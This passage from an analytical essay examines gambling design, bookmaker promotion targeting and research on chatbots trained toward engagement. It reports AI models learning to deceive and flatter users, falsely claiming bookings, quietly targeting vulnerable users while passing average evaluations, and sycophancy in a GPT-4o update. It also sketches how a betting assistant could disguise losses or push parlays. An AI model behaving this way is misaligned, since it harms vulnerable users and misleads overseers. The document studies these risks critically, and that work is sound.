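Schüll spent years interviewing gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). Some gamblers told her they played no longer to win but to stay in what they called the machine zone, a trance-like state in which they stopped thinking about their worries, their money and other people. On this account, a win is useful mainly because it pays for more time at the machine.

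Psychologists have since tried to measure the zone. *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* compares it to flow, the effortless concentration people may feel when absorbed in a task. Flow is usually considered healthy, but this version is "dark" because people may spend more time or money than they planned. Problem gamblers describe their attention becoming extremely narrow, along with pleasant feelings, and many say they want to be alone to reach this state.

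*Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* reports a correlation between deeper absorption and depression, which suggests that some people use the machines to escape a low mood. This evidence is weaker than the experiments on disguised losses because it is only correlational, and Schüll's interviews describe the zone well but can't show how common it is. The speed and continuity of the game could plausibly produce this absorption, but so could a person's need for it.

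### Do the machines create problem gamblers or attract them?

Perhaps people who are already depressed or impulsive seek out slot machines, and would harm themselves some other way without them. Some evidence fits this explanation. Barton and colleagues report that slot machines attract a higher proportion of people with depression than other forms of gambling do. In the experiment by James and colleagues, impulsive players kept playing longer after the wins stopped.

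Selection can't explain everything, though. Dixon and colleagues found that students without gambling problems reacted physically to disguised losses much as they did to wins. When researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a game, the players' personalities can't account for a difference between the groups. These experiments are short and the stakes are low, so they show that a feature can change behaviour for an hour or less, not that it can cause an addiction.

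Studies of availability cover longer periods but are harder to interpret. After starting to gamble, machine gamblers tend to seek treatment sooner than other gamblers, which could mean that the machines do harm faster or that they attract people who were already more troubled. People also tend to gamble more in areas with machines, but companies may put machines where people already want to gamble. Norway's 2007 ban on slot machines provides a better test. Afterwards, regular machine gamblers gambled less and reported fewer problems, which suggests that they did not all switch to other forms of gambling.

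The two explanations are compatible. In the experiment by Graydon and colleagues, the number of disguised losses affected higher-risk and ordinary gamblers differently, so a feature may do most of its harm to people who were already vulnerable. An embedded agent with access to betting records could identify those people far more easily than a gambling machine in a bar could.

### What a conversation could copy

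In a companion app, the agent is the reward, and anything that keeps users there has to come from its replies. A bookmaker's assistant describes a gambling product that already supplies the wins and losses and takes the money, so the assistant can rely on the product's mechanisms instead of reproducing them.

Of the four mechanisms, unpredictable reward seems easiest to copy. A companion could be affectionate on some evenings and cool on others, or occasionally share a secret. App designers have known about the idea for years. Nir and Far's *Variable Rewards*, from a blog about habit-forming products, attributes the pull of email partly to the chance that the next message will bring social contact or a business opportunity, and notes that the pull fades once every message is open. But it is doubtful that variable rewards without money work as they do in gambling. Gunschera (2026) reports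 findings that challenge the view that problematic social media use is neurobiologically similar to established addictions. A chatbot's replies also differ much more in wording than in value, so a user may not experience them as wins and losses.

Conversation is also slower than slot play. If it takes 20 seconds to read a message and answer it, an hour has room for 180 exchanges, less than a third of the spins that even a slow slot player gets through. The results from James and colleagues hint that longer gaps might not weaken persistence, but they tested gaps of ten seconds in a game with cash prizes. A bookmaker's assistant can encourage persistence more directly by giving away bets. If one chat in ten ends with a free £5 bet and customers can't predict which, the bookmaker is using a random-ratio schedule to reward them for opening the chat, and the reward is itself another gamble.

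An agent can also hint at something it is holding back, such as a tip for the late match. This creates uncertainty, but uncertain rewards have little power unless the uncertainty is resolved, according to a summary of research by the Centre for Gambling Research at the University of British Columbia. A slot machine resolves it within seconds, hundreds of times an hour. An agent that keeps hinting but never delivers will probably just annoy people.

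Near-misses transfer more easily to sports betting, because sport produces them without weighted reels. A parlay (an accumulator in Britain) is a bet on several results, or legs, that pays only if all of them happen. If there are *n* independent legs, each with an even chance, the parlay wins with probability *1/2ⁿ* and misses by exactly one leg with probability *n/2ⁿ*, so it nearly wins *n* times as often as it wins. A four-leg parlay has a 6.25% chance of winning and a 25% chance of missing by one leg.

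DraftKings, an American bookmaker, built a promotion around this before the 2025–26 NFL season. Customers who opted in to its "Ghost Leg" offer got one token to use on a parlay of three or more legs in the first two weeks. If exactly one leg lost, DraftKings removed it and paid out on the rest. The company advertised the offer with the line "We all know the feeling of losing a parlay by just one leg," and said that more than 30 million parlays had lost that way in the previous season.

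The token is worth having because it raises the chance of some payout on a parlay with three even-chance legs from one in eight to one in two. The advertising uses near-misses, reminding customers of bets they almost won to interest them in the next one. DraftKings presumably hopes that customers will still be building parlays in the third week, when the tokens no longer work.

An assistant could make near-misses personal by telling a customer that his parlay failed because of a single corner in the 89th minute, then offering to build a similar one for tomorrow. Clark and colleagues found that near-misses motivated only players who had made the choice themselves, and parlay bettors usually choose their own legs. The sceptical findings on near-misses also apply here, since a stronger urge to bet may not lead to a longer session. But if the assistant can place the next bet in the same chat,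 the urge has very little time to fade.

Disguising a loss is even easier in words than in sounds. If a customer places five £2 bets in a day and one returns £4, the assistant can congratulate him on his winner and leave out the £6 he has lost overall. It can do this for any bet at any time, whereas a slot machine needs a payout to celebrate. An assistant that instead said "you're £6 down today" might have much the same effect as the negative sound in the experiment by Scarfe and colleagues. No one appears to have tested either message on people betting with their own money.

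Conversation would probably make it harder to keep gamblers absorbed. Gamblers in the zone want to be left alone, and an assistant that asked them questions would interrupt them. If slot companies add agents, the agents may be most profitable when they say almost nothing and just remove interruptions, for example by topping up the balance when a player says "same again". Users of a companion app, however, could become absorbed in the conversation itself, though at a much slower pace than on a slot machine.

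The gambling mechanisms fit nicotine poorly because a vape delivers nicotine on every puff, so there is no losing outcome for an agent to present as a near-miss or a win. Unpredictable rewards would have to come from something added to the device, like the coins and prizes on the URSA Pocket.

A betting assistant that works more slowly than a slot machine can still be expensive for its users, because hourly loss also depends on the stake and the house edge. The assistant can suggest a bigger stake or steer the customer towards bets with a higher edge. If a bookmaker keeps 5% on a single bet and the odds multiply, a four-leg parlay returns *0.95⁴*, or about 81% of stakes, for an edge of 18.5%. Moving a £10 bet from a single to that parlay raises the customer's expected loss from 50p to £1.85. DraftKings told investors in August 2025 that a larger share of parlays had increased its margin,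 so a company using an assistant to raise revenue would have good reason to make it recommend them.

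## How do betting companies choose whom to push, and what would a talking agent add?

A bookmaker that gives everyone a free bet wastes much of the money, because many of the people who claim one would have bet anyway. It can waste less by predicting how each customer will respond. An uplift model is a statistical model that predicts how much an offer changes a customer's behaviour, compared with making no offer. A betting company earns money from losses, so it can score each customer like this:

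*score = predicted loss with the offer − predicted loss without the offer − cost of the offer*

The company can't observe the same customer in the same week both with and without the offer, so it usually runs an experiment. It sends the offer to a random half of its customers, then uses the model to estimate how the difference between the two halves varies with betting history.

Suppose a casino app has to decide who gets $20 of free credit next week. Ann plays on some Saturdays and doesn't lose much. Ben loses heavily when he plays, but he has stayed away for several days since a very bad night.

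| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss in a week when they play | $20 | $600 |
| Chance of playing without the offer | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of playing with the offer | 90% | 60% |
| Predicted loss without the offer | $10 | $240 |
| Predicted loss with the offer | $18 | $360 |
| Cost of the offer | $20 | $20 |
| Score | −$12 | +$100 |

The offer raises Ann's chance of playing by 40 percentage points and Ben's by only 20, but Ben gets the credit because he loses thirty times as much when he plays. The model has no variable for addiction, but it uses records such as deposits, stakes and the gaps between sessions, and a customer who is chasing losses will stand out in all three. A customer who enjoys the game and can easily afford $600 a week will stand out too, and the model isn't designed to treat the two differently.

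Ben's score also depends on his absence. If he were certain to play next week anyway, the credit would change nothing and his score would be −$20. Heavy losers who might otherwise stay away therefore tend to score higher, and some of them are staying away because they are trying to stop. This is probably the most worrying property of uplift targeting, and it would arise even if nobody at the company had thought about it.

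### Predicting harm from the same records

A company could use the same records to train a second model that predicts harm, for instance whether a customer will later ask the company to block them. Ann's predicted risk might be 1% and Ben's 30%. If the company withheld free credit from everyone above 10%, Ben would get none, and the company would give up the $100 it expected to make from him.

Models of this kind raise many false alarms, because most customers are not in trouble. Suppose that 200 of a company's 10,000 customers are heading for serious harm, and that the model catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag 160 people who are at risk and 490 who are not, so about three in four flags will be wrong. The flags are therefore a poor basis for closing accounts but a good one for withholding bonuses, since a customer flagged by mistake just misses out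 on $20 of casino credit.

### What former DraftKings staff described

On 19 September 2026, The New York Times reported that DraftKings had built a model to find profitable targets for promotions and had shelved another that predicted harm. Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) quotes the investigation at length. Jayden Butts, a former data analyst, said his job was to test the promotions model on real customers of the online casino. Each week the model used a customer's recent activity to calculate a score that staff called "elasticity", and customers with below-average scores got fewer incentives. Butts said the core question was "Is this person going to give us more than we're ...", which amounts more or less to whether an uplift score is above zero. According to Tupikova's *NYT* (2026), the model dates from 2023 and ranked players by how much they would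 lose per promotion.

Because this model predicted casino losses, it was mostly predicting how heavily people would play. Skill helps some sports bettors do better than others, but it doesn't help anyone at slots. Casino games bring in a third of DraftKings' revenue, although the company offers them in only a fraction of the places where it operates.

The harm model came from a separate team. Jake Shannin, one of its members, told the Times that even simple rules were better than guessing at identifying customers who would later need help. The team was ready to present its work to company officials in early 2025, but the meeting never took place. Two former employees said that DraftKings had also shelved two other attempts to build something similar. Two more said they had warned that the targeting could exploit problem gamblers and were told not to add any protections.

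Lori Kalani, DraftKings's chief responsible gambling officer, said that its leaders had made a "collective decision" against predictive technology for problem gambling because "it wasn't evidence-based", and that the existing system was better. This position is defensible, because a model can be better than guessing and still be poor, and the false alarms in the example above would be a real problem for a company that had to act on every flag. But DraftKings seems to have trusted predictions enough to decide who got bonuses, and it could have used Shannin's model for that decision too.

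Kalani also argued that the promotion tools are no different from the ones other companies use to bring in customers. In *DraftKings Is Using AI to Supercharge the Harms of Online Behavioral Advertising*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Nishar (2026) largely agrees that the tools are similar and concludes that all advertising based on people's recorded behaviour should be banned. Under a narrower standard in a publication from McMaster University's DeGroote School of Business, targeting is manipulation when, among other things, a system picks out high-risk players because they respond more to rewards. Ben would be a borderline case, because the model picks him mainly for the size of his losses and he responds less than Ann does.

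DraftKings gave a fuller answer in November, after three Democratic members of Congress asked about its VIP programme and its use of AI. It said the programme does not target problem gamblers. *DraftKings Rejects VIP Targeting Claims in Congress Reply* (Mitic, 2026) reports that the company described safeguards, checks on its VIP staff and limits on how it uses AI. It also denied targeting people who are likely to lose but withheld figures on losses and revenue, according to *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors* (Tupikova, 2026).

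The denial and the former employees' account could both be true. A company can aim at revenue, never discuss targeting losing customers, and still end up with a model that ranks Ben above Ann. Data on who receives the promotions and how much those people lose would do more to settle the matter than any statement about intentions. The Times account is also limited because it comes from people who have left the company and describes a 2023 model that DraftKings may no longer use.

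A day after the Times story, CBS News quoted a former employee of FanDuel, the other big American sportsbook, who said that the company used customer data to find people who were taking a break from gambling and entice them back. If he is right, FanDuel was pursuing the kind of wavering customers who get high uplift scores, whether or not it used a formal model.

### Betting badly on purpose

Jake Pearson, a reporter for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, tested DraftKings' safeguards by behaving like Ben. *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026) describes the ten-week experiment. Pearson began as a cautious bettor who might stake $40, then chased his losses with bigger and bigger bets until he was putting $1,500 on a game. He lost $10,000 in total.

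About a week in, he lost $1,800 on basketball in one night. The next day an email welcomed him to the "DraftKings VIP Showcase", a sort of audition for the VIP programme. He also received promotions during binges. While he was placing 64 bets on the French Open in two hours, a notification offered to boost his profits if he bet on tennis. In one weekend he played 500 rounds of online blackjack, about half of all the bets he placed during the test.

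One DraftKings customer received his first safety prompt after he had lost thousands of dollars in a week. The company sent it because the law required it to, not in response to his betting. He clicked "I Understand" and kept betting.

This is one reporter's experience with one account, with no second account for comparison. Someone who staked the same amounts and won might have received the same email, in which case DraftKings was rewarding the amount staked and the timing was a coincidence. Pearson's experience shows that obvious loss-chasing didn't stop DraftKings from sending an invitation. It can't show that the loss-chasing caused the invitation, or how often this happens to real problem gamblers.

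ProPublica later found a real customer with a similar story. In *He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings* (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026), Joe Early, a restaurant manager, says a DraftKings representative contacted him three times soon after he joined, inviting him to try the VIP programme. Over two years he bet more than a million dollars, lost more than $100,000 and reached the second-highest VIP tier. The perks included dinner at the Boston Celtics' arena and a chance to shoot hoops on the court. As he rose through the tiers, he crossed thresholds that DraftKings says it uses to identify potential problem gamblers.

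DraftKings sent Early nearly 300 responsible gambling messages, or about one every two and a half days. He doesn't remember any of them interrupting his betting, and says "you're getting pummeled with promos at the same time." So the company had some grounds to suspect a problem while it was still rewarding him. Early's case may not be typical, because reporters went looking for it and customers whose VIP status did them no harm have little reason to talk to ProPublica.

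Several regulators have reacted to these stories. Massachusetts is investigating DraftKings' promotional targeting and Maine is monitoring its use of AI, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026), and the company denies wrongdoing. Pearson's *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* (2026) adds that Louisiana, where a state gambling official called ProPublica's findings "very troubling", is examining how betting companies entice their customers. Ohio's regulators have proposed limiting when apps can send advertisements to customers who have opted into responsible gambling tools, which would at least stop a company from sending someone a safety message and a bonus on the same afternoon.

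### VIP hosts

The email Pearson received was the first step towards getting a VIP host, a betting company employee who keeps in personal contact with high-spending customers and offers them rewards. Hosts are the closest human precedent for an agent embedded in a betting app because they know the customer's name and betting record, chat with the customer, and can give away money.

The Wall Street Journal's *A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling. Betting Apps Kept Her Hooked* (2025) explains that companies assign hosts according to how much a customer bets. It draws on internal documents from the bookmaker PointsBet, where VIP sports bettors were 0.5% of customers and brought in more than 70% of revenue in 2019 and 2020. The average VIP therefore brought in more than 460 times as much revenue as the average customer outside the group. With that much revenue per VIP, a company can afford to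 pay someone to make friendly conversation with them.

Fischer, the psychiatrist in the Journal's story, sometimes bet tens of thousands of dollars on a single spin. As her losses grew, she texted her sister that she had a gambling problem, but she kept receiving VIP offers. One Tuesday her host messaged her "How was your weekend?" and then offered her $30 in casino credits for every $1,000 she wagered on slots.

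This offer rewards volume, so Fischer would have had to keep playing to keep earning. If the slots had a house edge of 10%, she would have lost $100 on average for every $1,000 she staked and received $30 in credit, which she could use only to gamble. The small talk took the host a few seconds and may have made the message feel like it came from a friend, although it isn't clear from the Journal's account whether she would have played less if the same offer had come as an ordinary notification.

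Senator Richard Blumenthal and two other Democrats have been questioning FanDuel about its VIP programme since August 2026. ReadWrite's *FanDuel VIP Program Faces Lawmakers’ Questions* (2026) reports that they are seeking records after a video featuring the baseball player Bryce Harper raised questions about marketing to at-risk gamblers. In October, according to Tupikova's *Blumenthal Widens VIP Probe to Sportsbooks, Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026), they also questioned DraftKings, BetMGM, Caesars, Fanatics and the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet on future events.

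Most of what the public knows about hosts comes from journalists and lawsuits, and so from customers who were badly hurt. The public lacks a comparison between customers who got a host and similar customers who didn't. The companies are well placed to make one, and may have done so if they already run experiments on bonuses.

### The lawsuits

Customers and one city have taken many of the same complaints to court. Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel in April 2025 under its consumer protection ordinance, alleging that they use promotions to exploit people with gambling problems. In March 2026, lawyers who had been involved in a social media addiction trial against Meta and YouTube sued both betting companies in a Massachusetts state court. LegalReader's *After Social Media Win, Attorneys Turn Their Sights Toward Online Betting Apps* (2026) quotes their allegation that the companies can see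 "users' concerning betting patterns" and respond with personalised bonuses and notifications that push those users to gamble further.

Two New York residents filed a class action in federal court on 27 April, alleging that FanDuel and DraftKings combine deceptive interface design, targeted promotions and behavioural tracking to keep people betting (Claim Depot, *Class action claims FanDuel and DraftKings designed platforms to drive compulsive betting*). Another proposed class action, filed in federal court in Massachusetts within two weeks of the Times investigation, accuses DraftKings of using AI to identify vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose and then enticing them with promotions (Law360, *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges*).

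The Pennsylvania case also names the National Football League and Genius Sports, a data company, which the plaintiffs accuse of supplying data that helps the sportsbooks target promotions (Front Office Sports, 2026). It gives the most detail about individuals. One plaintiff, Sage, says he bet more than $1,645,000 on FanDuel, almost all of it during games, and lost more than $133,000, about 8% of what he staked. He plainly never had $1.6 million to spend, so he must have staked the same money many times, as a slot player does. He also says he borrowed $40,000 from family members and $25,000 from loan sharks (Popular Information, *New lawsuit alleges DraftKings and FanDuel are digital heroin*). The other plaintiff, Thompson, puts his losses at nearly $2 million. He says he took out second and third mortgages on a home that later fell into foreclosure (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

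Bloomberg Government's *NFL, DraftKings, FanDuel Sued Over Addictive Product Designs* lists unjust enrichment and a breach of Pennsylvania's consumer protection law among the two men's claims. Both say they had bet for years at betting shops or through bookies without trouble, and that the problems began with the apps. If their history is accurate, it is evidence against the idea that they would have come to the same harm wherever they bet. But apps differ from shops and bookies in many ways, such as being open at all hours and taking bets on the next play, so even a court that believed both men completely might struggle to determine how much of the harm came from targeted promotions.

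These are all allegations. None of the cases appears to have reached a trial or a ruling on the facts by early December 2026.

### How much is up to the customer?

The industry mainly replies that adults choose to gamble and that companies help those who get into difficulty. Jason Robins, who runs DraftKings, told Fortune (2024) that "there is some onus on the individual in these situations, too." He accepted that the company has a role and pointed to tools that let customers cap their monthly spending or their time. DraftKings also has a team that looks for customers who are betting for too long or spending a worrying amount, and an employee may then contact them to slow them down. Joe Maloney, president of the Sports Betting Alliance, a trade group, made a similar case for FanDuel to CBS, stressing that problem gamblers are rare. He and Kalani both say that customers who lose money are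 paying for entertainment.

This argument has some merit. Most gamblers come to no lasting harm, and a ban on rewarding heavy spenders would take perks away from many people who can afford their losses. Companies also need the betting records that critics object to in order to find customers at risk. But "few and far between" is less reassuring when a tiny share of customers supplies most of the revenue, as at PointsBet. According to National Council on Problem Gambling figures cited by Front Office Sports, gambling problems are at least twice as common among sports bettors as among gamblers as a whole.

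The argument from individual responsibility is also weaker when the company knows something about the customer that the customer doesn't. Ben may believe he is free to ignore a $20 credit. If he could see that it raises his chance of playing from 40% to 60%, and his expected losses by $120, he might well ask the company to stop sending these credits. Voluntary limits help people who have recognised the problem and choose to set a limit, which people who gamble compulsively often fail to do.

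### From a few hundred VIPs to everyone

An embedded agent would first make personal contact profitable with customers who lose much less. Suppose a host costs the company $100,000 a year and looks after 200 customers, or $500 each. If the host's attention raises a customer's losses by 5%, it pays for itself only with customers who would otherwise lose more than $10,000 a year. An agent with the same effect that costs $5 per customer would pay for itself with anyone who would otherwise lose more than $100. Even if the agent raised losses by only 1%, the threshold would be just $500. These numbers are invented, but a chatbot does cost far less to run than a host's salary, and the difference is large enough that the conclusion holds even if the chatbot is much less persuasive than a host.

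A talking agent would also make it profitable to push people like Ann, who loses too little to justify a $20 credit. A friendly message about Saturday's games might cost five cents, and if it raised her chance of playing by only five percentage points, the company would expect to make $1 from it. Losing $1 is unlikely to harm Ann. But among millions of customers, some will have small losses only because their gambling problem is just beginning, and no company would have paid a human host to talk to them.

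An agent may do worse than a host in some respects. Being a VIP appeals to people partly because most customers aren't one, so a companion that comes free with every account confers no status. An agent also can't join a customer for a steak dinner, and Early's story suggests that such perks can mean a lot to people.

On the other hand, an agent is available at three in the morning, when a host is asleep and a customer may be trying to win back the evening's losses. It can also check every bet and every previous message before it replies, while a host with 200 customers will forget most of what they say. Memory of past chats made little difference in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but that trial did not involve betting records or money, and remembering a customer's payday is more useful to a bookmaker than remembering ordinary personal details.

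An agent's low cost could also make protection cheaper. The harm model in the example flagged 650 people, and phoning them all would take a lot of staff time to reach the 160 who are at risk. An agent could ask each of them how things were going, without offering a bonus, and stop mentioning bets to anyone who gave a worrying answer.

Automation would also change what outsiders can learn. The public knows about elasticity scores and the shelved harm model because people who worked on them talked to reporters. A company that replaces its hosts with software will have fewer employees who see customers being pushed and feel uneasy about it, but it will have complete transcripts. Fischer told her sister that she had a gambling problem. If she had typed the same words to an agent, the company would have had a dated record of them and of whatever offer the agent made next, and a regulator or a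 court could demand both.

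## Could an assistant learn to push consumption without being told to?

A bookmaker's assistant could push bets because someone at the company told it to. It could also end up pushing them even if nobody at the company wanted it to, because engineers trained it on a signal such as how long customers chat, or because the company tested many versions and kept the ones that earned more.

### A written instruction

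Companies usually steer an assistant with a system prompt, which is text that the language model reads before each conversation and that users normally can't see. A bookmaker's prompt could include the line "If the customer mentions leaving, offer the next match." The people who wrote and approved that line would know about it, a regulator could demand the dated file containing it, and the company could delete it in a minute.

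Such a line would probably work, because models have become good at staying in character. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The rate at which the model broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth.

### Training on what users do

Training leaves no such line to find. The clearest published recipe comes from Chai Research, whose companion app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wanted to make the app's chatbot more engaging without paying people to rate its replies. Their method has four steps:

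1. Take past conversations and label each of the chatbot's replies 1 if the user carried on afterwards, or 0 if the conversation ended there.
2. Train a second, smaller model, called a reward model, to predict that label from the reply and the conversation before it.
3. When a user sends a message, have the chatbot write several possible replies (normally four).
4. Score each reply with the reward model and send the one with the highest score.

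The reward model estimates how likely the user is to carry on after each possible reply, given the conversation so far, and the app sends the reply with the highest estimate.

Suppose a bookmaker copies this method, and the man who has lost £60 types that he ought to stop. The table gives invented scores for four possible replies. The last column shows what would happen if the bookmaker had labelled replies by whether the customer bet within the hour.

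| Candidate reply | Score if trained on carrying on | Score if trained on betting |
|---|---|---|
| "Good idea. Sleep well." | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| "You're £60 down today. Shall I set a limit for tomorrow?" | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| "Rough night. There's a match in Spain in ten minutes." | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| "That referee robbed you! Was it ever a penalty?" | 0.71 | 0.12 |

If the bookmaker trained the assistant on whether customers keep chatting, it starts an argument with the man about a penalty, which may keep him from betting for a while. If the training signal was whether customers bet, the assistant tells him about the Spanish match. Neither reward model contains a rule about people who want to stop. "Sleep well" scores lowest on both because customers who have said they want to leave tend to do so after that reply.

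Showing customers the highest-scoring of several candidate replies can make a rare behavior common. If the chatbot writes a pushy reply 5% of the time, at least one of four candidates will be pushy in *1 − 0.95⁴*, or about 19%, of turns. With sixteen candidates, the figure is 56%. If a pushy reply always scores highest, customers will see one that often, even though the underlying chatbot hasn't changed.

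Chai's method had large effects. In live tests, it lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%. In one thirty-day test, the researchers compared three reward models, each with its own group of new users, against the same chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
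| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best reward model would have raised that to about 13. The researchers measured use, not wellbeing, so the extra users may simply have been enjoying themselves.

At a bookmaker that did this, the engineers would know which signal they had chosen, but perhaps not what the assistant had learned from it. They would leave behind the labelled conversations and the reward model. If the company had kept the model, an investigator with access to it could give it pairs of replies, one pushy and one not, and see which it scores higher. That would be better evidence than most internal memos.

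### What the signal teaches

Companies that train a model on user reactions don't always get the behaviour they expect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's AI assistant to get more "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They used reinforcement learning, which changes the model so that it writes high-scoring replies more often. The most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts in a live test. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model had learned to end chats, roughly the opposite of what a company selling attention would want.

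When the researchers cut the weight given to hearts to a third, the gain shrank to 9.7%, but the helpfulness score fell by about 4% instead of 16%, and they no longer saw the model repeating its goodbyes.

Nie and colleagues had a similar problem with Meta's chatbot characters. They trained reward models to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes or leave a thumbs-up, and concluded that neither was suitable for direct reinforcement learning. For example, users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is often flattering them, so a model trained on thumbs-ups would learn to flatter. They instead relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators, and used the user signals only to help choose training examples.

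Even so, people who used their twelfth version in a live test engaged 2.9% less, although the reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time. The team then set a ceiling of 65% on that preference rate, and engagement rose again in later versions. This mitigation worked, but it protected engagement, so a version that held users' attention by making them miserable could pass the same check.

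A training signal based on sales would be closer to what a bookmaker or vape company might use. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write pairs of sales pitches for real products, asked 20 simulated customers to choose one pitch from each pair, and trained the models on the winners. After one form of this training, simulated customers preferred a Llama model's pitches to those of the untrained version in about 56% of comparisons, and human readers preferred them about as often. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, although the researchers had told the model to be truthful.

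That is only about three extra misleading pitches in a thousand. A second model, Qwen, became more misleading under one form of training but sold almost no better, so it isn't clear that the dishonesty increased sales. But the result does weaken one likely defence, because a bookmaker could show a regulator a system prompt that forbids pressuring customers and the trained assistant might still pressure them.

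### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to treat vulnerable users differently. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations.

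In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs, violence or theft. Most rated sensible advice highly, but a small group rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The background text for this group included hints that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could also learn to target them without the hints about gullibility, using other differences in the background text.

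In a booking setting where the software for buying tickets failed, the model learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets. The researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the booking model started talking users out of their trips, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. Filtering helped more in some of the other settings. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data.

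These users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to relapse. It does show that a model can learn to identify such users without being instructed to, which makes it a conversational counterpart to the uplift model. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from the same kind of training.

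Vulnerable customers might have much more influence over training at a betting company than in the experiment. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gave each user in the experiment equal influence, but some betting customers lose more money than others. VIPs supplied most of PointsBet's revenue, so a reward model trained to predict revenue there would learn mostly from them.

### Why an average test misses it

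Suppose an assistant pushes consumption on 80% of the customers who are trying to stop and 1% of everyone else. If 2% of customers are trying to stop, it pushes about 2.6% of customers overall and would pass a test that allowed 5%. If the testers use invented customers with no betting history, the assistant may not recognise any of them as trying to stop, in which case the result would be about 1% however many were tested.

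Williams and colleagues found something close to this. Their manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference in scores. Adding safety examples improved the scores, but the model still manipulated people.

When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning was not much help because it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. An auditor would do better to report results separately for each group of customers, using histories like those in the training data. Bookmakers have those histories and outsiders usually don't, so a bookmaker would have to run the test itself or give a regulator access.

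Public tests are still useful for finding habits that a model shows to everyone. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models with 660 prompts designed to provoke dark patterns. Three language models judged the replies, and human experts checked samples of their judgements. One of the six categories, "user retention", covers attempts to build a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. A prompt might ask the chatbot to talk to the user every day.

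User retention appeared in 77% of the relevant conversations, compared with 48% for dark patterns overall. Its rate ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Newer models have not clearly improved. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly 40 models, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. User retention was again the most common category, at 75.2% in English and 72.4% in Chinese, compared with about 29% for dark patterns overall. The overall rates of 48% and 29% aren't comparable because *DarkBench+* used different categories and prompts.

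Neither team checked whether the behaviour labelled "user retention" made anyone stay longer, and a warm answer to a lonely person is not always manipulative. The prompts also invite the behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are surely lower. Still, nobody had told these models to sell anything. A bookmaker that builds an assistant on one of them may get a chatbot that acts like a friend before the bookmaker trains it on betting.

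Kran and colleagues also couldn't systematically test the private system prompts that companies add to their products, so their benchmark, *DarkBench*, would miss a written instruction to sell. This limitation is common. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, notes that researchers almost never test the chat interfaces people actually use.

### Keeping whichever version earns more

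In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some customers one version of a product and the rest another, then compares the results. Each month, a bookmaker might test two versions of its assistant that differ only in tone and keep the one that earns more. If the winner earns 1% more each time, revenue per customer will be about 13% higher after a year. If pushier versions earn more, the assistant will become pushier over time, even if nobody instructs it to be pushy or trains a reward model.

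The product managers would see that version B had won, but they might never read its conversations. The evidence would be in the list of versions and the measure the company used to choose between them. An investigator could also run the first and last versions on the same customer histories and compare the replies. The drift may be slow, because a few heavy losers make betting revenue so noisy that a 1% difference is hard to detect. A company might therefore choose versions by a steadier measure, such as how many days customers come back.

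OpenAI made a choice of this kind in April 2025. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report that engineers had made many candidate updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies from one called HH and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered users and was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April.

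Training helped produce the flattery before the A/B test selected it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process.

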